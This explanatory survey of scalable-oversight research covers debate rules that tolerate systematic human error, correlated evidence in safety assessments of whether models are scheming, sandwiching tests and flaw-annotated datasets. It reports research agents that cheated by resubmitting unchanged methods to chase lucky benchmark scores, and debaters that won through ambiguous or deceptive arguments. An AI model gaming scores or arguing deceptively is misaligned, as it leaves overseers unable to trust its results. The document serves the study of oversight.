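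AISI's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a rule that allows for systematic mistakes. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that no one knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose a set of up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such set.

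The rule protects against false claims because Bob can choose exactly the questions that people get wrong. This works whether the errors are random, follow a simple bias or occur in every human evaluator, as long as they are rare enough. However, Bob can also overrule correct answers, so some true claims will lose.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 10 answers. If Alice's case is a single chain of reasoning, Bob can break it by overruling one answer. If she has 11 arguments that share no questions, and any one of them would establish her claim, at least one survives.

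Such a rule needs a way to represent Bob's choices, since a full list of overruled questions could be too long to write out. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff decides whether to overrule each question and then returns to the saved state, so earlier questions can't influence his later decisions. The organisers can check his overruling rate by sampling: if he overrules none of 300 random questions, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. However, Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance, and the post leaves open how to build up his decisions gradually during the debate.

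Real debaters also have limited ability, so the rule can at best cover sets of errors that a debater can describe efficiently, such as those caused by a tendency to believe confident answers. The post describes this version as promising but offers no proof.

#### Which questions count

The fraction ε is undefined until someone specifies how common each question is. The post considers both the questions people normally receive and the questions that trained debaters put to them. People who do well on ordinary questions may do worse in a debate, because the debaters could steer towards the rare questions that people get wrong. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions but half of the debate's questions come from that 1%, they will be wrong on at least half of the debate's questions.

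Both choices have a drawback. If the limit on Bob applies to ordinary questions, every question relevant to a specialised claim might fit within the 1% that he can overrule, so Alice could hardly ever win. Wei Dai made a similar objection in a comment on the post, using the example of deciding whether a computer program ever stops. The programs relevant to any one case are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overrule every useful answer.

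If the limit applies instead to the questions asked in debates, Bob can no longer do this. Developers can also observe these questions, whereas they may not know the ordinary distribution. But they would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about questions chosen by skilled debaters, and people's ability to answer such questions is what is in doubt.

#### Choosing ε without the answers

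Dai also asked how to measure ε without true answers to compare with the human ones. Geoffrey Irving of AISI replied that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and that comparing these with the ordinary human answers gives some information about ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly, though Irving said this option "isn't amazing".

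Comparing ordinary evaluators with a better-resourced team reveals only the errors that extra effort removes. Any mistake the two groups share stays hidden, as in the table of references above, so the estimate of ε may be too low. Tuning ε by its effect on progress shows the most caution developers can accept, but gives no evidence that human errors are rarer than the chosen ε. The rule therefore doesn't require developers to know where people are wrong, but it still depends on a limit on how often they are wrong, which nobody can measure directly.

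Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, argued for a more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Manipulation pushes their errors in a particular direction, while other causes produce mostly random errors. *Can we trust the judge* proposes modelling the judges in debate experiments with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones and their general readiness to accept answers.

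The non-experts in the earlier experiment with GPT-3.5, for example, accepted about 82% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. If their impressions of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions of equal width, as the standard model assumes, the means are only 0.61 standard deviations apart. Removing the non-experts' leniency would raise the share of wrong answers they reject from 38% to 62%, but lower the share of right answers they accept from 82% to 62%. Better calibration would leave most of the problem unsolved. Fitting the model also requires known answers, so it can't be used to check whether the same figures apply to harder questions.

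### Adding up correlated evidence

Shared error is also a problem when developers decide whether a new model is safe. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, AI agents help research the safety of their successors. The research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not "scheming", meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents themselves are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

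Evidence can be correlated even when every individual paper is sound. In one example, ten papers all suggest that a model is safe but rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers would look just as reassuring if the model were scheming. The probability is then about 17%, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

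The shared assumption acts like the shared error that limits a panel's accuracy, but it is harder to measure because there may be only one assessment and no record of how similar ones turned out. Bowkis and colleagues add that groups of papers can be dependent even when no two are correlated, as in the earlier example of three evaluators. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't may fail at once.

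They doubt that existing oversight methods solve this. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain judgements that depend on each other. Relying on a few key papers would make the judgements easier to combine but would require trusting whoever chose the papers. They suggest borrowing from engineering safety, where analysts draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a network addresses shared error only if the analysts know which assumptions the evidence shares.

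#### Responses

One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' online summary thought they had overstated the risk of false confidence. People who know that AI research contains errors will give it less weight, so millions of AI-written papers might count for only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort. But giving each paper less weight is not enough if readers still treat the papers as independent. A hundred papers that each cut the odds of scheming by a tenth would together reduce its probability from 50% to 0.003%. Readers would have to limit the total weight they give to papers that share a weakness.

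Another reader compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how defaults were correlated using data from a period when house prices only rose, and the estimates failed when prices fell. This supports the argument that correlations measured under familiar conditions may not hold in new ones. A third reader, who works on testing physical AI systems, argued that engineers can at least measure whether tests cover the relevant situations. That would make part of the assessment easier to supervise, though the reader agreed it would not solve the problem of correlated evidence.

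Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic about the research itself, arguing in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much empirical work on alignment resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science often corrects its mistakes over time, but point out that a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone notices the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, similarly distinguishes tasks where researchers can safely learn by trial and error from tasks where they can't.

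Automated research already works where good measures exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in smaller models. For all ten, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Gains from optimising against only one benchmark did not carry over, which suggests that using several measures with different flaws made the results more reliable.

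The agents also looked for errors to exploit. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Commonly, a cheating agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. The researchers could check for such lucky scores using other benchmarks. They chose these problems partly because benchmarks, not open-ended human judgement, decide whether a solution works, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating research that depends on such judgement.

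### Tests with hidden answers

Researchers can test an oversight method before they need it by using questions whose answers they know but the evaluators don't. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the basic design, often called sandwiching. It uses tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current AI models can't. Non-specialists attempt the tasks with an AI model's help, and the researchers compare their answers with the specialists' answers. Because the comparison uses correct answers, it can reveal any kind of error, including one that all the non-specialists share.

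The design assumes that a method that helps novices catch mistakes known to experts will also help experts catch mistakes nobody knows about. The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues in *Confirmation Bias* gives a reason to doubt this, because the advantage people get from knowing things the models don't will shrink as models improve.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that research completed after a model's training data ends could be a second source of hidden answers. Evaluators can judge the model's predictions or plans without seeing the results, and researchers can then use the results to score those judgments. This relies less on expert opinion, but it covers only questions that research has settled.

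Tests with people can also expose faults that theory misses. AISI notes that dishonest debaters in OpenAI's human experiments could win by using ambiguous language or building arguments whose flaws were hard to find. A later technique, cross-examination, lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent to expose shifts in meaning. People can't be restored to an earlier mental state, so human trials can only approximate cross-examination and the debate rule that uses a saved copy of Bob.

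#### Whether evaluators find the real flaw

An evaluator can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Someone who distrusts all long proofs rejects many faulty ones, but this habit fails when the faulty proofs are short. The datasets in *FindTheFlaws* therefore record where the error is, what it is, or both, so researchers can check whether an evaluator has found it.

| Dataset | Source of the flawed solutions | Who checked them | Doubts that arose |
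|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (95 questions) | GPT-4 inserted errors into expert solutions | The researchers | Four flawed solutions still reached the right answer |
| Adversarial MedQA (319 questions) | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians per question | 97 questions marked unreliable |
| CELS: law, surgery and Lojban (113 questions) | AI models argued for both possible answers | Two or three specialists per sentence | A lone reviewer objected to 16% to 23% of sentences, depending on the subject |
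| GPQA Diamond Plus: science (191 questions) | GPT-4 wrote drafts, and experts made most of them more deceptive | Experts, mostly with PhDs | Seven more questions set aside over disagreements |
| Python650 (648 programs) | GPT-4 inserted bugs | Test cases and two programmers per program | A computer science lecturer had to settle 32 cases |

The doubts were fewest where answers could be checked without relying on opinion, as with test cases for programs. Even there, programmers found problems in the AI-written arguments for the correct verdict in 323 of the 648 cases. A judge who accepts such an argument reaches the right verdict for partly wrong reasons, and a test that counts only right verdicts would not detect this.

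Recording the flaws also helps to separate random error from systematic error. Recchia and colleagues suggest two reasons why debates might become less accurate on harder questions. Judges may find the arguments harder to follow, or they may make errors that reward debaters for false but persuasive points. Overall accuracy could be the same in both cases, but only the second gives debaters an incentive to become less honest during training. Researchers can look for the second cause by checking whether the points that win debates identify real flaws.

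Testing with these datasets assumes that the planted flaws resemble those that evaluators will face. Experts tried to make many of them subtle enough to fool non-specialists with internet access, which makes them harder to detect than ordinary mistakes. But an expert or a test had to identify each flaw before it entered a dataset, so a high detection rate doesn't show whether evaluators would catch flaws that all the experts missed.
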